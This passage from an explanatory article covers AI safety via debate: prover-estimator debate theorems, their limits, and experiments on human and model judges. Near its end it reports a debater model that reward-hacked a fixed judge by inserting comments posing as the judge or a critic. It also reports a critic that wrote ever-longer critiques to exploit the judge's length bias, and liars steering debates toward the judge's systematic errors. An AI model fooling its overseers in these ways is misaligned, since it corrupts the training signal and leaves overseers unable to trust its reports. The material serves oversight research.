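He does have to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he treated the four modules as independent, all four would be correct with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32 per cent. That would contradict his statement that the program is certainly broken, and Alice could gain by saying that his opening probability was too low.

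The rules also allow Alice to profit from her own mistake. If she knew which block was faulty and Bob didn't, she could steer the debate there, say that Bob's 63/64 was too high and gain 63/64. That is about 250 times the 1/256 she earns from an honest Bob when her program is correct. A reader of the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked about this case. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same heuristics, as if they were the same model or similar ones. He added that if Alice is a much stronger model, the result fails, and we should expect arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't defend against.

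### Provable and stable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a correct program. He says it is certainly broken but spreads his doubt thinly across the parts, so he is only slightly wrong about each one. The theorem places two conditions on honest Alice's argument so that she still earns something.

The first condition is provability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting up questions provable if a single strategy within Alice's abilities correctly answers the main question and every subquestion, for all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of questions. Alice must therefore know that her subclaims are true. Obfuscated arguments fail this condition because they consist of subclaims that Alice can't settle.

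Irving explained in the discussion of the 2025 post why stability isn't enough without provability. The algebra behind IP = PSPACE could make nearly any argument stable, but only by adding claims about polynomials, and a debater who can answer the original question might be unable to settle those claims.

The second condition is stability. Let $M$ be the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, and let $z^*$ be the correct answers. The rule is $\rho$-stable at $z^*$ if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every probability distribution $D$ over sets of answers in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

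$$\Pr_{z\sim D}[M(z)\ne M(z^*)]\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the claim is that a drug works, and the rule is that more than half of 60 trials must support it. In fact, 40 do. To overturn the claim, Bob needs at least ten of those 40 trials to come out wrong together. If he gives each of them a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the average number of wrong trials is at most $40\varepsilon$, so ten or more can be wrong with probability at most

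$$\frac{40\,\varepsilon}{10}=4\varepsilon.$$

The stability parameter is therefore 4. To make it look certain that the drug is useless, Bob has to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some trial, and Alice can continue the debate on that trial.

If only 31 of the 60 trials had supported the drug, a single mistake would overturn the result, and $\rho$ would be 31. When a claim needs all $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ equals $q$. The program with four modules is therefore also 4-stable, and a contract with 1,000 passages has $\rho=1000$.

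The 2026 correction changes what it means for each answer to be nearly right. The preprint used conditional probabilities (the probability of each answer given the ones before it), while the revision uses marginal probabilities (the overall probability of each answer). Suppose, for example, that Bob goes through the four modules in order and claims that exactly one is at fault. He gives the first a 3/4 probability of being correct. Assuming all earlier modules are correct, he gives the second 2/3, the third 1/2 and the fourth zero. His marginal probability for each module is then 3/4. If the program has no fault, each marginal probability is off by only 1/4, but the last conditional probability is off by 1, so a condition that covers only small errors in conditional probabilities doesn't cover this lie.

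The preprint also required $\rho$ to be less than 1. Barnes called this a strong requirement in the 2025 discussion, since the error in a claim then had to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. With marginal probabilities, no useful rule could meet it. If some combination of wrong answers overturns the claim, Bob can give that combination probability $\varepsilon$. Each answer is then wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while the claim is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so $\rho$ must be at least 1. The revised theorem lets errors grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level and increases the stakes by the same factor.

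### Completeness, soundness and 1/256

Let $V^{A,B}(x)$ be Alice's total reward on question $x$ when the debaters use strategies $A$ and $B$. Completeness means that an honest Alice can count on a minimum reward. If her arguments are provable and $\rho$-stable, each for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, she has a strategy $A$ such that for every Bob, however much computing power he has,

$$\mathbb E\left[V^{A,B}(x)\right]\ge\frac1{\rho^{d+1}}$$

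on all but at most a fraction $2\gamma$ of questions. The average here is over the random draws within the debate.

Alice's strategy is to answer truthfully, name the true direction of Bob's error, and move to the subclaim on which he is most wrong. Let $e_k$ be the size of his error in round $k$. By stability, his probabilities for the subclaims imply a wrong answer with probability at most $\rho e_{k-1}$, so Alice's average reward in round $k$ is at least

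$$\rho^{-k}(e_k-\rho e_{k-1})=\rho^{-k}e_k-\rho^{-(k-1)}e_{k-1}.$$

What she may lose in one round, she regains in the next. Added over all the rounds, including the human verdict, the terms cancel and leave $\rho^{-d}e_d$. Her opening reward is worth $\rho^{-(d+1)}(1-e_d)$ on average. Her total is therefore at least

$$\rho^{-(d+1)}+e_d\left(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\right),$$

which is never less than $\rho^{-(d+1)}$. For $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, this minimum is $1/4^4=1/256$.

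Suppose Bob says that a correct program is certainly broken. To stay consistent, his estimates must be off by at least 1/4 for some module, 1/16 for some function and 1/64 for some block. The reviewer then approves the block, and Alice gains 1/64. An honest Bob would have lost only 1/256, a quarter as much.

Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For every strategy $A$ within her abilities, Bob has a reply $B$ such that

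$$\mathbb E_x\left[V^{A,B}(x)\right]\le\frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $L(x)$ is the correct answer and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. The average is now over questions as well. If Alice is right about 90 per cent of programs, she can average at most $0.9/256$ plus the margin. If she is always wrong, she can average no more than the margin.

This bound doesn't depend on provability or stability, so Alice can't escape it by splitting her claim into fragile, unanswerable pieces. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without stability, the protocol may fail to reward correct answers, but it still gives a dishonest Alice no advantage on average.

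Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average reward to check whether training worked. If she averages $0.95/256$ against a Bob whose margin is $0.01/256$, the soundness bound implies that she answers at least 94 per cent of questions correctly. Her reward is informative only if Bob plays as well as the theorem requires, because she could earn as much by lying to a careless Bob.

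### An estimator who need not know the truth

In the 2018 and 2024 protocols, honest Bob had to know which of Alice's statements was false. In prover-estimator debate, he only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. When he gave every block of the broken program a 63/64 probability of being correct, he was wrong about all 64, because one was certainly faulty and the rest were certainly correct. He still counts as honest because Alice couldn't have improved on his numbers.

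Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt a definition from work on outcome indistinguishability by Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors. Let $h(x)$ be Bob's probabilities and $g(x)$ the true answers. The two are indistinguishable to within $\delta$ if, for every test $f$ that someone with Alice's abilities could carry out,

$$\left|\,\mathbb E_{x,\,z\sim g(x)}[f(x,z,h(x))]-\mathbb E_{x,\,z\sim h(x)}[f(x,z,h(x))]\,\right|<\delta.$$

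The first average uses the true answers, and the second uses answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Suppose 400 broken programs each have a fault in one of four modules. One possible test is to bet that the longest module is at fault. If that is true of about 100 programs, this test can't distinguish Bob's equal probabilities from the truth. If it is true of 200, Alice could beat Bob's probabilities by always choosing the longest module, so Bob should have given that module a higher probability of being at fault. He has to account for every pattern that Alice could exploit, but not for patterns that are too hard for her to detect.

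The proof constructs such a Bob for each Alice. The construction starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. If some test can separate these from the truth, it adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference, then looks for another test. This procedure, online gradient descent, is a standard method for improving predictions step by step, and it guarantees that no successful test remains after a limited number of adjustments. The final Bob consists of those adjustments and calls on Alice's strategy to carry them out, so his computation can be measured relative to hers.

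But nobody can follow this recipe in practice, because each adjustment requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "cannot be run". The theorem shows only that for each fixed Alice, there exists an honest Bob who needs a feasible amount of computation. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on the 2025 version of the protocol and reported that it did not elicit truthful reasoning.

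Bob's honest strategy depends on which Alice he faces, so the order in which the debaters choose their strategies also matters. Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob plays his best reply, which makes the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. A selfish Bob works as well as an honest one here, because his best reply gives Alice no higher a payoff than the honest reply would.

### The price of each extra subclaim

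The number of calculations that Bob may need is proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question. The exponential factor appears because Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers, and $q$ yes-or-no subclaims have $2^q$ combinations. The proof needs a number of adjustments proportional to the square of that, and Bob must then write out all $2^q$ probabilities.

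| Subclaims $q$ | Combinations $2^q$ | Cost factor $2^{3q}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.1 billion |
| 20 | about 1 million | about $1.2\times10^{18}$ |
| 60 | about $1.2\times10^{18}$ | about $1.5\times10^{54}$ |

Each additional subclaim multiplies the required computation by at least eight, which is manageable for the four modules but not for the 60 drug trials. A small margin $\eta$ also increases the computation, and $\eta$ must be well below 1/256 for the theorem to separate honest from dishonest play. If $\eta$ is a tenth of 1/256, $1/\eta^2$ is about 6.6 million. With four subclaims and three rounds, the whole expression is then about $10^{12}$ times the length of the question, not counting a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

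These are upper limits, and a trained Bob might need far less. If the 60 trials were interchangeable, he could describe his beliefs with 61 probabilities, one for each possible number of wrong trials. In general, though, the theorem is useful only if $q$ stays small as the questions get longer. Small groups of evidence can still be quite stable. If three trials all support a drug and the majority decides, two must be wrong to change the result, so $\rho$ is only 1.5.

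Stability reduces the amount of searching. An argument with three levels and 60 subclaims per claim has 216,000 final claims, but with $\rho=4$ its minimum reward is 1/256, the same as for the program with 64 blocks. Stability doesn't reduce the search for the program, because its number of blocks is already equal to $\rho^3$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the number of debates needed for a useful training signal to grow roughly in proportion to $\rho^{d+1}$, which would mean hundreds of debates in both cases.

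### Right on average, or right every time

The soundness bound covers the average over many questions, so the dishonest debater can still finish ahead in most individual debates. When Alice's broken program had a hidden flaw, she gained 1/64 in 63 cases out of 64 and lost 63/64 in the other. Repeating the debate about the same program might not help, because Alice could take the same path and reach the same block each time. Bob breaks even only over many programs, some of which have their flaw in the block she reaches.

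An average can also hide rare mistakes. If Alice gives a wrong answer to one question in 1,000, the bound on her average reward falls by only a thousandth of 1/256. A developer would need very many debates to notice the difference, even if that one question mattered more than all the others. The average also applies only to a particular mix of questions, so it gives no assurance if the mix changes after training.

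In October 2026, Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who had corrected the theorem proposed a protocol whose guarantee applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues again have Bob choose the subclaim, but now at random.

1. Alice splits her claim and states an answer to every subclaim. If her answers don't imply her claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
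3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that he gets from the same calculation, and the debate continues there. At the last level, a human judges the claim.

Suppose Alice falsely says that the drug works and that 40 of the 60 trials support it. At least ten of those 40 answers must be false, because otherwise more than half of the trials would really support the drug. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false one. Over three such levels, his chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 64, so Alice would lose at least one of 293 debates with 99 per cent probability. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss shows that she made a mistake.

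Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the trials, not anything about the trials themselves. Li and colleagues prove that his chance of success is at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever rule combines the subclaims. They measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had used to count how many questions a randomised verifier needs. A bound of $\rho$ on this quantity is equivalent to $\rho$-stability, so the new protocol handles the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate.

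### Correct arguments that lose

Both protocols reject correct arguments when a small error could change the answer. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, all acceptable. Under the rules of Li and colleagues with $\rho=4$, Alice loses as soon as she splits the contract into passages, because one bad passage would change the answer.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice doesn't lose outright, but she can't earn the reward the theorem guarantees for stable arguments. Bob says that the contract is certainly bad and gives each passage a doubt of 1 in 1,000. Alice chooses a passage, a lawyer approves it, and she gains 1/1000. With one round and $\rho=4$, a stable argument would have earned her at least 1/16. Bob behaves exactly as he would if the contract had one hidden flaw. Raising $\rho$ to 1,000 would let the argument qualify as stable, but the guaranteed reward would fall to one in a million,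 and the formula for the required computation would contain $2^{3000}$.

Li and colleagues defend the restriction for fuzzy subjects. Their example is a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50, since a single mistake would reverse the majority. They think we should be suspicious of any argument that depends this heavily on each piece of evidence when every piece requires a fuzzy human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

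This defence works less well for proofs, programs and contracts, which often do depend on every step. For such arguments, Li and colleagues prove that no cleverer set of rules can avoid the cost as long as human judgment is a black box. If every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the final questions are all different, then Bob and the judge together need at least

$$(1-2\beta)\,\rho^d$$

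questions to the human oracle to reach the right answer with probability $1-\beta$. For the contract, 90 per cent reliability requires at least 800 questions. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict this, because although the lawyer there reads only one passage, Bob still has to work out the lawyer's opinion of all the others. Li and colleagues conclude that progress beyond stable arguments will require some assumption about the structure of human judgment, or a way to exploit the limits on what Alice can compute.

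Barnes praised the technical work in the 2025 paper but called its title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". She thought the theorem should not much change anyone's opinion of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims, and that the protocol did not solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not provide one.

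Irving replied that he agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that their paper offers one route to stability and does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes expected a new title in the second version, but the July 2026 revision kept the old one. The paper itself claims only that the protocol mitigates the problem under certain conditions, which is accurate. The title overstates what the theorem proves about correct arguments that depend on every step.

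Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case sketch, suggested a way to test how often stable arguments are available. The debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook is more likely to use one proof than the other. Pfau pointed out that such arguments depend on taste, and it is unclear what independent evidence for them would look like.

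### Many pieces of evidence, one shared mistake

The 2025 preprint included a theorem on how to make unstable arguments stable. Alice would present many independent pieces of evidence and let the majority decide, instead of asking the judge one question. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that questioning the judge cannot establish that the pieces are independent, so people would have to know this some other way.

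*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post from August 2026, works out what happens if the pieces of evidence are not independent. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and says that nobody who does had checked the argument, but the basic calculation is sound. Suppose each of 25 pieces of evidence is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 28 billion cases. If they all rely on one source that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong just as often as the source, and more evidence from it doesn't help. A judge who checked the pieces one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

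A weak connection between the pieces is enough to cause trouble. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of $c$, then $s$ pieces are worth about

$$\frac{s}{1+(s-1)c}$$

independent ones. With $c=0.01$, this never exceeds 100, however many pieces Alice presents.

The post also describes the shared source as the worst case for whatever correlation exists, but a different pattern of errors is worse for a given error rate. If a problem made 13 of the 25 pieces wrong, chosen at random each time, in about 9.6 per cent of cases, each piece would still be wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the majority would be wrong almost twice as often as with the shared source.

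The July 2026 revision does not contain the theorem that the post addresses. The revised guarantees don't assume independence, because stability is defined through marginal probabilities, which allows errors to occur together in any pattern. If 25 pieces of evidence all support a claim and the majority decides, 13 must fail together to overturn it, so $\rho$ is $25/13$, or about 1.9. This value fully accounts for the 9.6 per cent in the example. The objection therefore doesn't affect the corrected theorems, but it still applies to anyone who wants to use a majority vote to get an error rate far below that of a single piece of evidence.

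Stability also doesn't make the evidence true. If 25 reports repeat the same mistake and the judge believes each of them, Alice's argument is stable but its conclusion is false. Bob can't gain by pointing this out, because the last reward depends on what the judge believes about the report in question.

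## What the judge must get right, and what experiments have found

The theorems about debate all rely on the judge to correctly answer the last small question, such as whether 15 is prime. If the judge gets it wrong, the verdict can be false even if the debaters follow the rules.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate is right about every number from 1 to 16 except 15, which the judge thinks is prime. This judge is right on 94 per cent of the numbers. Alice can still win every debate with her false total of seven by counting 15 as the extra prime, because Bob then has no other false entry to attack.

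Let $e(z)$ be the probability that the judge is wrong about a final question $z$. A random check depends on the average of $e(z)$, while a debate against a liar depends on the largest value that the liar can steer towards. For this judge,

$$\frac1{16}\sum_z e(z)=\frac1{16}\qquad\text{but}\qquad \max_z e(z)=1.$$

Bob can also steer the debate. If Alice claims there are eight primes, she needs a second false entry, and Bob can attack that one instead. A lie therefore survives only if the judge would be wrong on every point Bob could attack. True claims are more vulnerable. If Alice honestly says there are six, Bob can attack her statement that 15 is not prime, and she loses if the judge gets that one point wrong.

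A majority vote among several judges corrects random mistakes but not shared ones. A dishonest debater who has learned which questions all the judges get wrong can steer the debate toward them.

### Prior beliefs and unfamiliar words

People share some mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a debater could open with a false statement that the judge already believes. The honest reply might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs, regardless of whether the logic is valid. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge. They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's bias, which would help only if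 bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

A judge may also have to rule on arguments whose terms they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to whether the free functor is unique, given that free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. If the debaters agree on those premises, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this. They didn't know how well people check logic in unfamiliar vocabulary, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They thought it was fine for a debate to end in an honest admission of ignorance, but that a successful lie could be disastrous.

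### Irving's proposal on systematic error

In May 2025, Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He noted that both his institute's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda had identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. As in doubly-efficient debate, the debate replaces a computation $M$ that would be impractical to run in full. The developers who design $M$ decide when it consults people, whether it uses counterarguments, and how to train the judges. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of the questions, rather than that their errors are unbiased.

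$M$ is more likely to give a good answer despite those errors if the argument is stable. For example, the claim that a drug works because 40 of 60 trials support it still holds if people misread any three of the trials. The debaters can argue about what people would say, mistakes included, and the verdict will be right. For the contract, one misread passage can change the verdict.

Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions: whether the full computation would be safe under every such disturbance, and whether training for debate produces one of those disturbed versions. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe before the choice of protocol matters, although he thinks some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias. As an example, he notes that many organisations plan to have AI systems do safety research under scalable oversight. People love to be optimistic about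 new safety schemes, so they could all err in the same direction when judging one.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the lying debater exploited particular weaknesses of the judge. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers had trained the judge on four or six randomly chosen pixels of a digit's strokes and left it unchanged during the debates. The two debating programs could reveal only stroke pixels and couldn't lie about them. For each move, a program searched through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge's reactions.

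| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one false digit added 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 points with four. Without a commitment, the honest program had to reveal pixels that made the true digit score higher than all nine others, and the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. With a commitment, the honest program could choose its pixels to rule out only the named digit. The liar still had nine chances per image, because the researchers played a separate game for each false digit and counted the image as a loss for the honest program if any lie succeeded.

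The honest program also did better when it moved second. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4 per cent of the time moving second but only 51.0 per cent moving first, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. An honest debater could have shown that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, if the rule had allowed it. Letting debaters reveal blank pixels might have prevented these mistakes without any change to the judge.

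The debaters in this experiment knew more than the judge, which stands in for thinking better than the judge. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie when they played informally, but they reported no win rates.

### Judges who could not read the story

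The next experiments used text instead of an image. Researchers took questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and showed the passage to the debaters but not to the judge. Alicia Parrish and her co-authors found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and his co-authors at New York University reported more success with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. One defended the correct answer to a question about it, and the other defended a tempting wrong answer. Each could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. After each round,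 the judge could end the debate or accept a small penalty to continue.

The judges were right in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. What the judges already knew explains little of either figure. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge started out giving each answer a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being right.

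The judge's errors show that the verdict depended on the honest debater's skill. In 46 per cent of the debates that the judge got wrong, or about 7 of every 100 debates overall, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or straight after switching sides. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the errors came from an expert obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and his co-authors therefore expect more skilful experts to make debate more reliable and consultancy less so.

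In an experiment with GPT-4 as the debaters and people as the judges, researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They thought GPT-4 might not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they hadn't found the right prompt.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges who could not see the passage being debated, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that some of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

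In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about QuALITY questions. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not use the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

### Questions with nothing hidden

A human overseer may have all the evidence and still not understand it. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and co-authors came closer to this situation by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller.

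Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would explain such mixed results. In their experiments, a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the first model argued for its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than one in which a consultant must defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

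The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
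| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases where it reached a correct verdict. With a critic in the transcript, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent.

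Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the critic's advantage may simply reflect how capable the models were overall. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that added mathematics, described the condition as a minimum level of judge capability.

A weaker debater can therefore be useless even if it is honest, because it may have nothing to tell the judge. The judge can also be too weak compared with the debaters. In 2025, Joshua Engels and his co-authors studied four oversight games, including debate, and measured the gap in strength between overseer and overseen using Elo, the chess rating system. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but that success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

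These studies compare a judge with the debaters. They don't show what happens when the liar is much stronger than its honest opponent, the case Irving and colleagues wanted to exclude by using two copies of one model.

### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested belief bias directly. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of their human judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims on the subject in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose between the claims before and after reading the debate.

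Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant improvement, but the final level is low. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a statistically significant change. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with so few judges the true final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 68 per cent. Because this group happened to start below 50 per cent, judges who tossed a coin after the debate would also have improved on average.

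*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that debate improved people's accuracy, by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. After debate, language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results from model judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it chose the correct claim 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent after it. With the true belief, it went from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent. In both cases, the debate reinforced the judge's existing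 belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved somewhat with the false belief, from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

### Rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can sway a judge. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, to use more jargon, to rely on first impressions or to contain logical fallacies. The 369 participants, who had not read the stories, each judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct answer.

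The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, whether that side argued for guilt or innocence. All four techniques appeared to help by similar amounts, but none had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers had first tested the rewritten debates on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. So the result shows that some rhetoric sways people, but not how often a debater would produce it.

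The opponent's speeches also stayed unchanged after the rewriting, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Pointing it out might have helped, since judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same order in all its debates, so the gap may instead have arisen because one side had the stronger case. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52 per cent, close to chance.

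### Adding more judges

Irving and colleagues suggested majority voting as one remedy for belief bias. Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges' answers and found that the majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving confident judges more weight produced 65.3 per cent. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not improve accuracy.

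Human judges in the debate and group-discussion conditions were individually right 61.3 per cent of the time, but those who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74.0 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked whether developers could improve alignment by giving more weight to training signals from confident raters. These results suggest that this might help, although about a quarter of the confident judges were still wrong, and a debater could learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

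Panels of models gained less because models tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-model juries on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury scored 89.61 per cent and the best single model scored 89.55 per cent. The strongest models shared most of their errors, so a majority vote rarely corrected a wrong verdict.

Discussion among copies of the same model could favour the wrong side. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who started in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges who started in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time. With different models on the panel, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so the correct view spread more easily. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and co-authors, which found that systematic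 judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

### Training against a fixed judge

A debater that trains for thousands of rounds has far more chances to find a judge's weaknesses than one that receives a single prompt. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of this using competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards.) One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who writes a critique of her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. The debating model learns from both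 roles, while the judge stays fixed. The correct answers are used only to measure the results, not for training.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by adding comments to her solutions that looked as if the judge or a critic had written them. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions did this. Her reward kept rising as her accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

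The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points. On tasks where nobody has the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

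The critic had to learn too. In preliminary trials, a critic that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic.

But a trained critic also exploits the judge's weaknesses. When the researchers didn't limit the length of Bob's critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

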